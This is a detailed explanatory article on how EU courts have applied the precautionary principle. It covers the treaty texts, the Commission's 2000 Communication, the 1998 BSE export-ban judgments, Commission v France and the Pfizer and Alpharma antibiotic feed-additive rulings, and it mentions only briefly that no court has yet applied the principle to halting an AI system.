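# The EU precautionary principle in court: acting before a risk is proved, and what that means for halting an AI system

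## What is the precautionary principle in EU law?

The precautionary principle in European Union law allows authorities to act against a serious risk before science has settled whether the risk exists or how great it is. EU institutions and national governments have relied on it to ban, withdraw or restrict products such as beef, animal feed additives, medicines and pesticides. Such steps are called protective measures. According to *The precautionary principle*, an official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a typical use is to stop the distribution of a product that is likely to be hazardous, or to order it off the market, when the data do not permit a complete evaluation of the risk.

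When a regulator bans a product because tests have shown that it poisons people, lawyers call that prevention. Precaution applies earlier, when there are signs of danger but the research is thin or contradictory, and waiting for better research would leave people exposed. No court is known to have ruled on whether the same reasoning could support an order halting an AI system of unproven danger, so any answer has to start from cases about food, drugs and chemicals.

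### The texts

Precautionary thinking came into EU law largely from outside. Ferri, in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* (2025), finds its first traces in the practice of a few European states, particularly Germany, and says it developed mainly in international environmental law. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the declaration on environment and development that governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under that principle, if serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective action to protect the environment. This rules out one excuse for delay but does not specify how strong the suspicion of harm must be, who judges it, or what the government should then do.

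In the same year the member states wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty. It is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which older judgments cite by its earlier numbers, Article 130r or Article 174. The article covers only environmental policy, which "shall be based on the precautionary principle" and on the principles of preventive action, correcting damage at its source, and making the polluter pay. Article 191(3) requires the EU to take account of the available scientific data and the likely benefits and costs of acting or not acting. The treaty does not define the precautionary principle.

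Ten years later, the EU defined the principle for food law. Under Article 7 of the General Food Law, a 2002 regulation, authorities may take provisional measures when an assessment of the available information has identified possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists. These measures are meant to secure the level of health protection the EU has chosen while the authorities wait for the information needed for a comprehensive assessment. Ferri names two later regulations, on chemicals (2006) and pesticides (2009), that also rest on the principle.

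### The courts and the two routes to them

Two courts in Luxembourg apply these texts. Companies normally challenge EU measures in the lower one, the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the higher one, the Court of Justice.

Disputes reach the EU courts in Luxembourg in two ways. In an annulment action, a company, a member state or an EU institution asks the EU courts directly to cancel an EU institution's act. In a preliminary ruling, a national court hearing a dispute that depends on EU law asks the Court of Justice what that law means or whether an EU act is valid, then uses the answer to decide the dispute. A national government's ban reaches the Court of Justice through a preliminary ruling, often because the government has prosecuted a trader for ignoring the ban. A ban imposed by the European Commission,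 the EU's executive, can be challenged either way. In the 1990s, the United Kingdom brought an annulment action against the Commission over its ban on British beef, while the National Farmers' Union challenged the same ban through the English courts.

In a preliminary ruling, the Court of Justice can also review whether the EU's own legislation is too lax. In Case C-616/17, a French criminal court asked whether parts of the pesticides regulation respected the precautionary principle. The Court of Justice found nothing to affect the regulation's validity. *Fact or Fiction* criticises the ruling, arguing that the Court tested the regulation's general adequacy and never concretely applied the legal standard it had just laid down.

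### From Dutch cheese to a general principle

In cases on the free movement of goods, the Court of Justice allowed member states to ban products under scientific uncertainty a decade before the treaty mentioned precaution. A state that keeps out a product from another member state has to justify the barrier, and protecting human health is one of the accepted grounds. The Court had to decide whether a state could rely on that ground when it could not prove that the product was harmful.

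*Eyssen* (1981) concerned nisin, an antibiotic that some cheese makers used as a preservative. Dutch law prohibited it in processed cheese, and the authorities prosecuted the firm Kaasfabriek Eyssen for holding stocks that contained it. Research had not clearly shown whether nisin endangered health. The Court still accepted the prohibition and, as Ferri recounts, pointed out that United Nations agencies, including the World Health Organization, had decided to study the risk of ingesting nisin from cheese and all other sources. In effect, the Court treated the agencies' decision to study the risk as a sign that the doubt was real.

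*Sandoz*, two years later, concerned national authorisation schemes for vitamins added to food and drink. Where science was uncertain about an additive's harmfulness and the Community (the EU's legal predecessor) had not fully harmonised the rules, each state could decide how much to protect its population, taking into account what that population ate. *Melkunie* (1984) went further. Dutch rules allowed no detectable active coliform bacteria in a millilitre of pasteurised milk product and, except in whipping cream, no more than 50,000 active micro-organisms. The company's products came from Germany, and it argued that they met German requirements that were just as good. The available data did not show the count at which harmless micro-organisms become dangerous, but the Court upheld the power to set a limit against a risk "merely to the health of some, particularly sensitive consumers". Ferri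 calls this a zero-tolerance approach.

As Ferri argues, these judgments show a generally deferential attitude to authorities that err on the side of caution. But the Court deferred because there were no common European rules on the point, so it left the member states to choose the level of protection. The judgments did not settle what the EU's own institutions could do to a product across the whole market, and the Court had not yet given the approach a name. It addressed the first of these matters in 1998, when it upheld the Commission's emergency ban on British beef during the "mad cow" crisis, using the treaty's environmental provisions to help justify a measure about human health.

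On 26 November 2002, the Court of First Instance held in *Artegodan* (available on BAILII) that the precautionary principle is "a general principle of Community law". It requires authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment, and to put those interests ahead of economic ones. Drug companies had brought the case to challenge Commission decisions ordering the withdrawal of several anti-obesity medicines. The treaty mentions precaution only under environmental policy, but one of that policy's objectives is to protect human health. The treaty also requires a high level of protection for health and for consumers, in the same terms as for the environment, and obliges the institutions to build the protection of health and the environment into all their policies. The court reasoned that if precaution serves to secure that high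 level of protection, it must also apply outside environmental policy.

The word "requires" imposes a duty, whereas the beef ruling had dealt with what the institutions may do. Two paragraphs later, however, the same judges accepted that, where science cannot establish a risk with sufficient certainty, whether to apply the principle generally depends on the level of protection the authority has chosen in its discretion. The duty is therefore considerably weaker than the definition suggests, because the authority largely decides what triggers it.

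*Artegodan* also calls for some care for a second reason. The companies won primarily because the Commission had no power to adopt the decisions, and the judges turned to precaution only in a further line of reasoning that assumed the power had existed. The famous definition could therefore be called an aside by the lower court, though it has lasted. Ferri takes it as given that precaution is now a general principle of EU law, but finds that its nature, its scope and the extent to which courts can enforce it remain uncertain.

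### The Commission's guidelines of 2000

The Commission set out its own account of the principle between the beef ruling and *Artegodan*. In January 1998, after complaints by the United States and Canada, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) found that the Community's import ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones breached the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health. Ferri writes that the ruling pushed the Commission to draft guidelines at a time when it was unclear what the principle meant or where it fitted into risk analysis.

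The outcome was the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). Its central idea is to separate two activities, which the courts have also kept apart.

Risk assessment is the scientific step, and it has four parts. For a new preservative, scientists first ask whether the substance can do harm (hazard identification), then what kind of harm, how severe, and at what dose (hazard characterisation). They estimate how much of it people are likely to consume (appraisal of exposure). Last, they combine these findings into an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm will be, with the uncertainties stated (risk characterisation). Knowledge can be incomplete at any of the four stages. Scientists allow for this in several ways, such as including a safety factor in an acceptable daily intake or assuming the worst case. The Commission concedes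 that combining worst-case assumptions will exaggerate the real risk, but doing so gives some assurance that nobody has underestimated it.

Risk management is the political step of deciding what level of risk is unacceptable and what to do about it. The Commission places the precautionary principle in this step and warns against confusing it with the scientists' own caution. In the hormones dispute, the United States and Canada had argued that precaution was already inherent in risk assessment, which would leave a government little to add once the scientists had reported. On the Commission's view, scientists report what they know and do not know, and people who answer to the public decide whether society should bear the remaining risk. Because this makes the decision a political one on complex facts, the EU courts look only for a manifest error of assessment (a plain mistake), a misuse of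 powers or a clear overstepping of the authority's discretion.

According to the Commission, an authority may invoke the precautionary principle when a preliminary, objective scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" that the effects of a product or process may be too dangerous for the chosen level of protection. Beforehand, someone must have identified a potential harm, and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, must have failed to determine the risk with sufficient certainty because the data are insufficient, inconclusive or imprecise. Authorities do not need to prove cause and effect or quantify the probability of harm. They may even rely on a minority of scientists, provided that the minority is credible and reputable. They may not use the principle to justify an arbitrary decision.

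Once the threshold is crossed, the authority may fund research, warn the public, issue a recommendation or do nothing instead of imposing a ban. If it adopts a measure, the Commission expects the measure to meet six conditions.

A precautionary measure must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. It therefore cannot aim for zero risk, and the authority must consider milder options that would protect people equally well, such as tighter controls, reduced exposure or provisional limits. A total ban can be excessive, though in some cases it is the only possible response. The Commission adds that if the damage would surface ten or twenty years after exposure, the authority should weigh those distant effects when it judges whether rapid action is proportionate, because the risk can be reduced only at the time of exposure.

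The measure must not discriminate: it must treat comparable situations alike unless there are objective grounds for a difference. It must also be consistent with measures already taken in equivalent fields where the data are complete. For example, a regulator that only requires labels for a well-documented danger would need to justify banning a similar product over a less certain one. The authority must also examine the benefits and costs of action and of inaction, in the short and the long term. This includes an economic analysis where one is feasible, as well as how well each option would work and whether the public would accept it. The Commission follows the case law in giving public health more weight than economic considerations.

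A precautionary measure is also provisional and subject to review, but it needs no fixed end date. It may stay in force as long as the science remains inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. Research must continue in the meantime so that the authorities can re-examine the measure. The Commission relies here on Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement at issue in the hormones case. That article permits provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient, if the state seeks the missing information and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

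The sixth condition concerns who must produce the evidence, which depends on the type of product. The law requires approval before sale for medicines, pesticides and food additives, so the company must do the scientific work to show that its product is safe. Most goods need no such approval, and users or public authorities may have to demonstrate that they are dangerous. A precautionary measure can shift that burden to the producer or importer, but the Commission insists that this must be decided case by case.

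The Communication is guidance and changes neither the treaty nor any legislation. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, endorsed its broad lines in a resolution reported by Agence Europe, and considered that the principle applies to national authorities as well as to the EU's own. The Commission had offered the Communication as a starting point for further work. In Ferri's judgement, the institutions never took that work much further, and the courts had to decide what the principle requires in practice.

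## What did the BSE cases decide?

On 5 May 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a worldwide ban on exports of British cattle and beef, although nobody had proved that the beef could make people ill. It did so in two judgments with nearly identical wording. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (Case C-180/96), it dismissed the British government's action to annul the ban. In *The Queen v Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (Case C-157/96), it told an English court that farmers challenging the ban had given no reason to doubt its validity.

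### What scientists knew in March 1996

The United Kingdom first detected bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in its cattle in 1986. BSE is one of a group of diseases in which the brain degenerates and looks like a sponge under the microscope. Sheep get a form called scrapie, and humans get Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, which generally affects older people. Scientists thought cattle had caught BSE from feed containing protein from sheep with scrapie. BSE incubates for several years, during which nobody could detect it in a living animal.

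The British government banned the suspect feed in 1988. In 1989 it banned the offal most likely to carry the infection, including the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The Commission also restricted exports, and by 1996 the only live cattle Britain could export were calves under six months old whose mothers were not known or suspected to have BSE. The authorities had therefore taken precautions for years in case BSE could infect people.

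On 20 March 1996 the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), a group of independent scientists advising the British government, reported on ten people under 42 with a previously unrecognised form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. Medical histories, genetic analysis and other possible causes had not explained the cases. SEAC had "no direct evidence of a link" to BSE but, without a credible alternative, considered exposure to BSE before the 1989 offal ban "the most likely explanation at present". It asked the government to have older cattle deboned in supervised plants and to stop farmers feeding mammalian meat and bone meal to any farm animal. SEAC concluded that if the government did so, the risk from eating beef was likely to be extremely small. The health secretary repeated that conclusion to the House of Commons the same day (Dorrell 1996, *CJD and Public Health*).

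According to the European Court of Justice, the EU's Scientific Veterinary Committee concluded on 22 March that the available data could not prove that BSE passes to humans, though it had always considered the possibility. It recommended applying the new British deboning rule to trade between member states, acting on meat and bone meal, keeping spinal cord away from meat, and doing more research. One member added that the data on muscle meat came from only nine cattle, too few to be confident that such meat was safe. On 24 March SEAC said it could not confirm whether BSE had caused the new disease.

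*Opinion of Advocate General Tesauro* (1997) gives a longer list of unknowns. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution that the judges are free to reject. SEAC did not know how hard it was for the disease to cross from cattle to humans, how much infection lay in tissues below the level tests could detect, when in the incubation period the infection appeared, or whether any dose was too small to do harm.

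None of these accounts mentions a recommendation to ban exports. On 25 March Dorrell (1996) told the Commons that SEAC did not believe further measures were justified "at this stage". According to Tesauro, the EU's veterinary committee had said that it would welcome any Community measure against the disease and the risk of transmission. That statement allowed for a ban, but the Commission itself decided to impose one.

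### The ban and its legal basis

The European Commission's *Emergency measures to protect against bovine spongiform encephalopathy* (1996), known as Decision 96/239 and adopted on 27 March, banned the United Kingdom from exporting live cattle, semen, embryos, beef, or mammalian meat and bone meal to any country. The ban also covered products from slaughtered cattle that might end up in food, feed, medicines or cosmetics. The Commission justified it on the grounds that a risk of transmission to humans "cannot be excluded" and that the uncertainty had created serious concern among consumers. It called the ban temporary but set no end date. It promised an inspection, a detailed scientific study and then a review, and required the United Kingdom to report on its progress every two weeks.

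The Commission relied on two directives on veterinary checks for its power to do this. They allowed it to adopt "the necessary measures" when a disease outbreak or anything else was likely to seriously endanger people or animals. The British government, the National Farmers' Union and nine companies in the cattle and beef trade argued that the Commission had exceeded that power.

The challengers first argued that nothing new had emerged. BSE had been around for a decade, they said, and the existing controls already assumed that it could infect people. If the ten patients had caught the disease from beef, they had probably done so before 1989, so their illnesses did not show that the current controls were failing. The British government called any remaining risk negligible.

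The European Court of Justice answered that the directives exist so that the Commission can intervene quickly. A rule that stopped the Commission from responding to new information because the disease was not new would defeat that purpose when the information significantly changed what people knew about the disease. SEAC's announcement was such information, because a link between BSE and the human disease "had ceased to be a theoretical hypothesis and had become a possibility". This reasoning is convincing on whether the Commission had the power to act, but less so on whether the old controls had failed, which the Court took up later under proportionality.

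The judges were also inconsistent about how strong the evidence was. They called the link a possibility, then nine paragraphs later called it "a probable link". A lawyer can therefore quote the first paragraph to argue for a lower threshold for action, or the second to argue for a higher one.

The exporters mainly objected that the ban covered the whole world, even though the directives dealt with trade inside the Community and other countries could decide for themselves whether to buy British beef. The Court found that the directives set no express limit on where or for how long a measure could apply. It reasoned that if the authorities may quarantine or destroy a dangerous consignment, they may also contain animals and products within a territory, which may sometimes require a total ban on exports. Otherwise, beef could leave for a non-member country and come back into the Community in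 another form.

The British government reasonably objected that containment suits a disease like foot-and-mouth, which spreads through the air and incubates quickly, whereas BSE came from feed and was not contagious. The Court never answered this directly, but it did say that scientists were still uncertain how BSE spread, and an export ban would in any case keep suspect meat away from consumers abroad.

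The challengers also argued that the Commission's real aim was to rescue the beef market, citing the Commission's reference to worried consumers and public statements by the commissioner for agriculture. This was an allegation of misuse of powers, which requires proof that an institution acted exclusively or mainly for a purpose other than the one it stated. The Court refused to take the phrase about consumers out of context. It found that the Commission's reasons, read as a whole, showed concern about transmission to humans, and that no document before the Court supported the British claim. An authority can evidently mention public anxiety without losing its case, provided that health remains the main purpose.

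The British government also complained that the Commission had not explained why the earlier controls were inadequate. The Court replied that the United Kingdom, the member state with the most experience of BSE, had just tightened its own rules, and that the Commission needed only to refer to this. The tighter rules also weakened the claim that there was nothing new.

### Proportionality and the central sentence

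The sentence lawyers remember from the case is in the Court's answer on proportionality. A measure must suit its aim, be the least burdensome of the suitable options, and cause no disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. In farm policy, however, the treaty gave the EU's legislature political responsibilities and wide discretion, so the Court would overturn a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", and the Commission did not have to prove that it had chosen the best solution.

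The Court noted that, at the time of the ban, there was great uncertainty about the risks from live animals, beef and derived products. It ruled that institutions facing "uncertainty as to the existence or extent of risks to human health" may take protective measures without having to wait "until the reality and seriousness of ..." (paragraph 99 of the British government's case and paragraph 63 of the farmers' case).

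The rule covers doubt about whether a risk exists at all, as well as doubt about its size. It is also only a permission.

Neither judgment mentions the precautionary principle, although it appears in the treaty article on environmental policy that the European Court of Justice cited for support. The Court referred to that article's aim of protecting human health, the high level of protection, the principle of preventive action, and the duty to build environmental protection into other policies. It did not explain why it left out the precautionary principle. The Commission's power came from the veterinary directives, and the Court used uncertainty only to help explain why the Commission's use of that power was not manifestly inappropriate. Nothing in the two judgments suggests that an authority without such a power could act on uncertainty alone.

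The judges then considered each banned product in turn. Before the ban, the only live cattle exported were young calves from apparently healthy mothers. But scientists did not know whether cows passed BSE to their calves, and the United Kingdom had no system for tagging cattle and controlling their movements, so nobody could be certain that a particular calf, or its mother, was free of the disease.

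For beef, the British government relied on research that had found no detectable infection in muscle, even from sick animals. The Court countered with the statement about the nine cattle and a 1994 finding that meat always contains some nerve and lymph tissue. It also noted that British inspectors began unannounced visits only in May 1995 and then found many slaughterhouses breaking the rules. According to *United Kingdom v Commission* (1996), the European Court of Justice's order refusing to suspend the ban while the case continued, 48 per cent of slaughterhouses were not complying fully in September 1995, and 34 per cent still were not a month later. Some of the failures concerned the removal of heads and spinal cords.

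According to the European Court of Justice, some cattle also went on eating suspect meal for at least five years after the 1988 feed ban, and by October 1995 there were 23,148 confirmed cases in animals born after the ban. The British government did not dispute that about 11,000 infected animals could not be traced to their herd of origin. A good part of the case for the export ban rested on these documented failures of enforcement. The science of transmission was uncertain, but the weakness of the existing controls was much less so, which makes the judgments a less pure example of precaution than their central sentence suggests.

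The Court's reasoning is thinnest for the other products. For tallow (rendered fat) and gelatin, it said that the Commission had shown "appropriate caution" by banning exports until it had examined the whole situation. For semen and embryos, it said only that nobody had definitively excluded the risk of transmission from parent to offspring. As a general test, that would permit almost any ban, because science can rarely exclude a risk definitively. The same committee that advised on the ban cleared semen within weeks, and the Commission lifted that part of the ban in June 1996.

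Tesauro argued that lifting the ban later did not prove it was unnecessary when the Commission imposed it, because the Commission had to decide urgently, amid great uncertainty, and had made the ban provisional. On this approach, a court judges a measure by what the authority could know when it acted.

### How urgency, seriousness and time limits counted

The challengers had offered milder options. The farmers proposed certificates or labels for beef from herds that had never had BSE and had never eaten animal protein. The government proposed a Community-wide ban on the riskiest tissues, or a Community version of its own ban on selling meat from older cattle. The Commission thought the tissue ban would take a long time to put into effect and would do little in countries with hardly any BSE. Tesauro thought certification could work only with reliable records of which animals had been in which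 herds, and the United Kingdom had none.

The European Court of Justice addressed all the alternatives to a general ban in a single paragraph. It held that the ban was not manifestly inappropriate, because the risk was serious, the situation was urgent, and the Commission had imposed the ban temporarily, until more detailed scientific information arrived.

The new human disease was fatal and had no known cure, so the Court treated even an uncertain link to BSE as a serious hazard. Because the matter was urgent, the Commission did not have to design a more targeted measure, such as a certification scheme, before it acted. It could also give less precise reasons, since the Court takes into account how much time an institution had to write them.

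The ban's temporary nature did most to justify it for products such as gelatin, for which there was little evidence of danger, because a short ban on a safe product does less harm than a permanent one. The farmers correctly objected that this ban had no time limit, but the Court was satisfied because the Commission had said the ban was temporary and accepted that it would have to review it. The directives also obliged the Commission to monitor the situation and to amend or repeal its measures as things changed.

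The Court hardly considered the cost of the ban. It recited the rule that a measure's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim, but it never weighed British farmers' losses against the benefit to health. The Commission had argued that exports outside the Community took only about 5 per cent of British beef production, and that the accompanying support measures were worth some 2.5 billion ecus (the Community's unit of account before the euro). The Court repeated these figures but did not rely on them. It also gave no separate answer to sheep exporters, who had complained that the ban ruined their business too because ferries could not run profitably for sheep alone.

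The Court also rejected the British government's claim of discrimination. Almost all European cases of BSE had occurred in the United Kingdom, so the Court did not consider the country's position comparable to that of other member states.

### How the ban was eased, and why France lost

The Commission began to loosen the ban in June 1996, long before the judges ruled on it. It lifted the ban on semen and allowed exports of gelatin, tallow and some related products, provided producers used approved methods under official control. In spring 1998, before the judgments, the Council of the European Union's *Emergency measures to protect against bovine spongiform encephalopathy* (1998) replaced Decision 96/239 and allowed exports of certain beef from certified herds in Northern Ireland. The EU did not repeal the new decision until 2006, ten years after the ban began as a temporary measure.

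From 1 August 1999, a "date-based" scheme allowed more British beef to be exported, according to the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2001), Case C-1/00. The scheme covered beef from cattle that were between six and thirty months old at slaughter and had clear records for their whole lives. Each animal's mother had to have lived for at least six months after the birth without developing BSE. Exporters also had to be able to trace the meat back to the animal so that the authorities could recall the meat.

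France's food safety agency warned in September 1999 that cattle might be catching BSE by a route other than feed or maternal transmission, and that no data yet confirmed the scheme's criteria. The Commission sent this opinion to the EU's Scientific Steering Committee, which replied that British cases were still falling, which gave no reason to suspect a new route, and that beef under the scheme was at least comparable in safety to beef from other member states. In December the French agency still saw risks that were "plausible but not currently quantifiable", and the French government refused to lift its ban. The Commission then brought an infringement action, asking the Court to declare that France had broken EU law.

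France's scientific case looked rather like the one the Commission had made in 1996, but France lost for a procedural reason. A government that considers an EU decision unlawful must challenge it directly and before the deadline, which France had missed. It cannot disobey the decision and then argue in its defence that the decision was unlawful. In December 1999 France sued over the Commission's supposed refusal to amend the scheme, but the European Court of Justice rejected that action because France had never expressly asked for an amendment. The Court therefore did not decide which scientists were right. On a preliminary point, it remarked that France had been arguing about health and scientific uncertainty for months, and that putting "the label precautionary principle" on those arguments "added nothing to their content".

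France lost only in part. Traceability was essential to the scheme, but when exports resumed, no binding EU rules ensured that British meat could be traced after being cut, processed or rewrapped in another member state. The Court accepted France's argument for such meat when it arrived without a distinct mark, and dismissed that part of the Commission's case. It found an infringement only for correctly marked or labelled products after 30 December 1999. The Commission had to pay a third of the costs.

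National governments keep some room to act before an EU rule takes effect. In 2000 the European Court of Justice allowed the United Kingdom to ban imports of cattle heads from other member states while a Commission decision against such material had not yet taken effect, according to its press release *The United Kingdom may prohibit imports of bovine heads* (2000).

France later won a BSE case by challenging the Commission's decision directly. In May 2003, the Court annulled the Commission's decision to lift a similar ban on Portuguese beef, because the Commission could not say from its inspections that Portugal had met the conditions (European Court of Justice, *The Court of Justice annuls the Commission decision to end the ban*, 2003).

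## What did Pfizer and Alpharma decide?

On 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, upheld an EU ban on two antibiotics in animal feed, although nobody had proved that feeding them to animals harmed people. The drugs' makers, Pfizer Animal Health and Alpharma, had each sued to annul the ban. Times Higher Education reported in *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002) that the same chamber ruled against both companies that day.

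The judges built on the sentence from the BSE cases that lets the institutions act before a risk is "fully apparent". They added the words "by reason of the precautionary principle", which the Court of Justice had not used, and then spent about thirty paragraphs explaining what the principle requires. They had more to explain because the facts were less alarming than in the BSE cases. The fear was that doctors might one day lose drugs they still rarely used.

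### How resistance could reach people

For decades farmers mixed small doses of antibiotics into feed because animals then reached slaughter weight sooner and on less food. A constant low dose favours the bacteria in the animal that can survive the drug. Those bacteria may also resist other drugs of the same class (cross-resistance). In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), heard by the Court of First Instance, both sides accepted that the practice endangered people only if resistance developed in the animals, passed to humans, and made a drug against dangerous infections less effective or useless.

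Resistant bacteria on meat from an unhygienic slaughterhouse could reach the human gut if they survived rinsing and cooking. They might then settle there and cause infections themselves, or pass their resistance genes to other bacteria that cause disease. Experts broadly agreed that excessive and inappropriate use of antibiotics in human medicine was the main cause of resistance in people, but they disagreed about how much the antibiotics in animal feed contributed.

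Pfizer's drug, virginiamycin, had been used only in animals for more than thirty years. But it belongs to the streptogramins, a family that includes two human medicines, pristinamycin and Synercid, which doctors rarely used. Hospitals were finding more and more bacteria that resisted vancomycin, the main treatment for certain infections in patients with weak immune systems, and Synercid looked like a possible treatment of last resort. If virginiamycin made bacteria resistant to the whole family, Synercid might not work when doctors needed it.

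### Denmark's ban and the committee's opinion

On 15 January 1998 Denmark told the Commission that it was banning virginiamycin in feed from the next day. The Danish government relied on a report by its state veterinary laboratory, according to the Spanish text of the judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (TJUE, the EU's Court of Justice, 2024). The laboratory had many indications that the drug selected for resistant strains of the gut bacterium *Enterococcus faecium* in pigs and chickens. Scientists had found one resistance gene, satA, in some of these animal strains and in strains that had infected hospital patients in France. The laboratory thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people, but said only that transfer of the gene itself could not be excluded. Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, so the laboratory saw no serious risk to public health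 for the time being, but it wanted to protect their possible future use.

The Commission asked its independent advisers, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition, to examine the Danish evidence. In its opinion of 10 July 1998, quoted in English in the article *Precautionary Principle*, the committee found that virginiamycin did not constitute "an immediate risk to public health in Denmark". It saw no new evidence that resistance moved from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut. Danish hospitals could still treat the relevant infections with other drugs. In France, where farmers had used virginiamycin and doctors had used pristinamycin for more than twenty years, only about 5 per cent of staphylococcus samples resisted pristinamycin.

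The committee shared the general concern about a reservoir of resistance genes in farm animals. It thought nobody could fully assess the danger until researchers had measured how much resistance came from livestock and compared it with the resistance from all other uses of antibiotics. It was firmly convinced that no harm would arise during that work, and very probably none for some years afterwards. Monitoring would meanwhile reveal any significant rise in resistance.

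Within a week, at a meeting of member-state representatives on 16 and 17 July, the Danish member presented a new study by B. Jacobsen and colleagues on the transfer of the satA gene between strains of *E. faecium* in the gut of live rats. Denmark argued that the study supported the view that resistance could pass from animals to humans under natural conditions. The committee had dismissed an earlier Danish test-tube experiment as artificial, partly because it used genetically similar bacteria, which exchange genes more readily. The rat study was done in live animals, but it also used closely matched strains, and it did not follow bacteria from a farm animal to a person. In November the committee stated that the study added no new information.

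The Council went ahead with a ban anyway. It also had a deadline. Sweden had banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986, and its accession terms let it keep that ban only until the end of 1998. By then the EU had to decide on Sweden's request to withdraw eight of these antibiotics in every member state. On 17 December 1998 the Council adopted Regulation 2821/98, which withdrew four of them: virginiamycin, Alpharma's bacitracin zinc, tylosin phosphate and spiramycin. Farmers in most member states could keep using them until 30 June 1999, and the Commission had to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000 in light of new research.

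Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma was the only manufacturer of bacitracin zinc in the European Economic Area. A company cannot normally challenge a regulation that applies to everyone, but this one had ended the companies' pending applications for new authorisations, so the court heard their cases. In June 1999 the court's president had refused to suspend the ban while the cases were being decided, according to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999).

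### What evidence the court required

Pfizer accepted that the institutions could act before any harm occurred, but argued that they first had to show that harm was probable. It said anything less would be a "zero risk" test that no manufacturer could pass, because nobody can prove that a chemical will never do harm. The Council agreed that zero risk was the wrong test, but replied that when new evidence casts doubt on the safety of a product authorised in the past, the company must still show that it is safe.

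The judges required less proof from the institutions than Pfizer wanted. A risk assessment need not provide conclusive evidence that the risk is real or that the harm would be serious, because precaution by definition applies where the science is uncertain (paragraph 142 of *Pfizer*). The institutions also did not have to wait for the harm to occur before acting (paragraph 141).

An authority may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (*Pfizer*, paragraph 143). The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available" when the authority acts (paragraph 144). The English wording comes from *Alpharma*, which repeats the passage almost word for word at paragraphs 156 and 157. The judges gave two reasons for requiring this minimum of evidence. First, scientists cannot show that an antibiotic in feed carries no present or future risk, so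 a ban on hypothetical grounds could reach any such product. Second, the law already required companies to obtain authorisation before selling these additives, which is itself a form of precaution.

A risk assessment has to consider how probable and how serious the harm would be, as well as whether the product can cause it (paragraphs 147 and 148), as in the Commission's four steps. For example, an antibiotic that can breed resistant bacteria in a chicken is a hazard, and to assess the risk, scientists have to consider how likely the resistance is to reach patients and how seriously it would harm them.

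The institutions must also decide how much risk society should accept, which the court described as setting a critical threshold for the probability and seriousness of harm (paragraph 151). They must act when a risk exceeds that threshold, despite the uncertainty. They may not aim for zero risk. They must secure a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest technically possible.

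Paragraph 153 lists what an authority may weigh when it sets the threshold:

- how severe and extensive the harm would be
- whether it would persist or could be reversed
- whether it might appear only after a delay
- how concrete the risk looks on present knowledge

The list allows an authority to act on a lower probability when the harm would be grave or permanent. Reversibility mattered a great deal in *Alpharma* because experts considered resistance "virtually irreversible". It fades, if at all, only long after farmers stop using the drug. The Council and the Commission argued that they did not have to quantify the risk, and the judges upheld the ban without asking for a figure.

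The judges counted this choice as part of "risk assessment", not risk management, but like the Commission in its Communication of 2000, they kept it separate from the scientific work. They accepted the Communication as a codification of existing law, although the Commission had published it more than a year after the ban and it could not bind the Council retroactively.

A scientific assessment must come before any preventive measure (paragraph 155). The authority must entrust it to experts, whose advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency. But a full assessment may need long and detailed research. If the data are too poor for one, the authority can still act when a measure appears essential given the level of risk it has decided is unacceptable. It can do so at very short notice if necessary (paragraph 160). It has to choose between waiting for better research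 and acting on the data it has (paragraph 161).

Even when the science is uncertain, the assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow. It must give the authority information reliable and cogent enough to understand the scientific question and decide "in full knowledge of the facts" (paragraph 162). A measure adopted without such an assessment is arbitrary, and the precautionary principle can never justify an arbitrary measure.

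Paragraph 165 applies this reasoning to the burden of proof. The Council had to show that it had acted after as thorough a scientific assessment as possible, and that the assessment had given it enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that there was a risk. It did not have to prove that virginiamycin endangered people. Pfizer therefore relied on the wrong standard in the part of its case that complained the institutions had not proved the danger.

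The judges kept to their usual limited review of complex decisions, but compensated by putting more weight on procedure. Under the precautionary principle, the institutions can seriously damage a company's legal position while their knowledge is incomplete, so it is especially important that they examine every relevant fact carefully and impartially (paragraphs 170 to 172).

### How the Council could depart from its scientists

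Pfizer's strongest point was that the EU's own experts had examined virginiamycin and found no immediate risk. At the hearing, the Council responded that nothing the committee wrote could influence its position, because the committee advised only the Commission. The judges rejected this argument (paragraph 195) because the Council had ordered no assessment of its own and had endorsed a Commission proposal that drew mainly on the committee's work. The Council was therefore responsible for how the Commission had used that work.

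The committee's opinion was still only advice. The committee had to give a reasoned analysis of the facts, and the institution had to ask the right questions and then check whether the committee's reasoning was complete, consistent and relevant (paragraphs 197 and 198). An institution that rejects the opinion must give specific reasons, at a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion (paragraph 199). It may rely on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of at least equal weight. If it rejects only part of the opinion, it may also use the parts of the committee's reasoning it accepts.

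The court left the final decision to the institutions for a constitutional reason. The European Parliament can hold the Commission to account, whereas committee members have scientific standing but no democratic mandate or political responsibility. The court said that scientific legitimacy is not enough to justify exercising public power (paragraph 201). But the institutions may depart from the committee's advice only to protect health. Pfizer alleged that they had really acted because of the Swedish deadline and media alarm. The court accepted that the deadline may have been an extra incentive, but found no evidence that it was the main motive or that press coverage had influenced the assessment.

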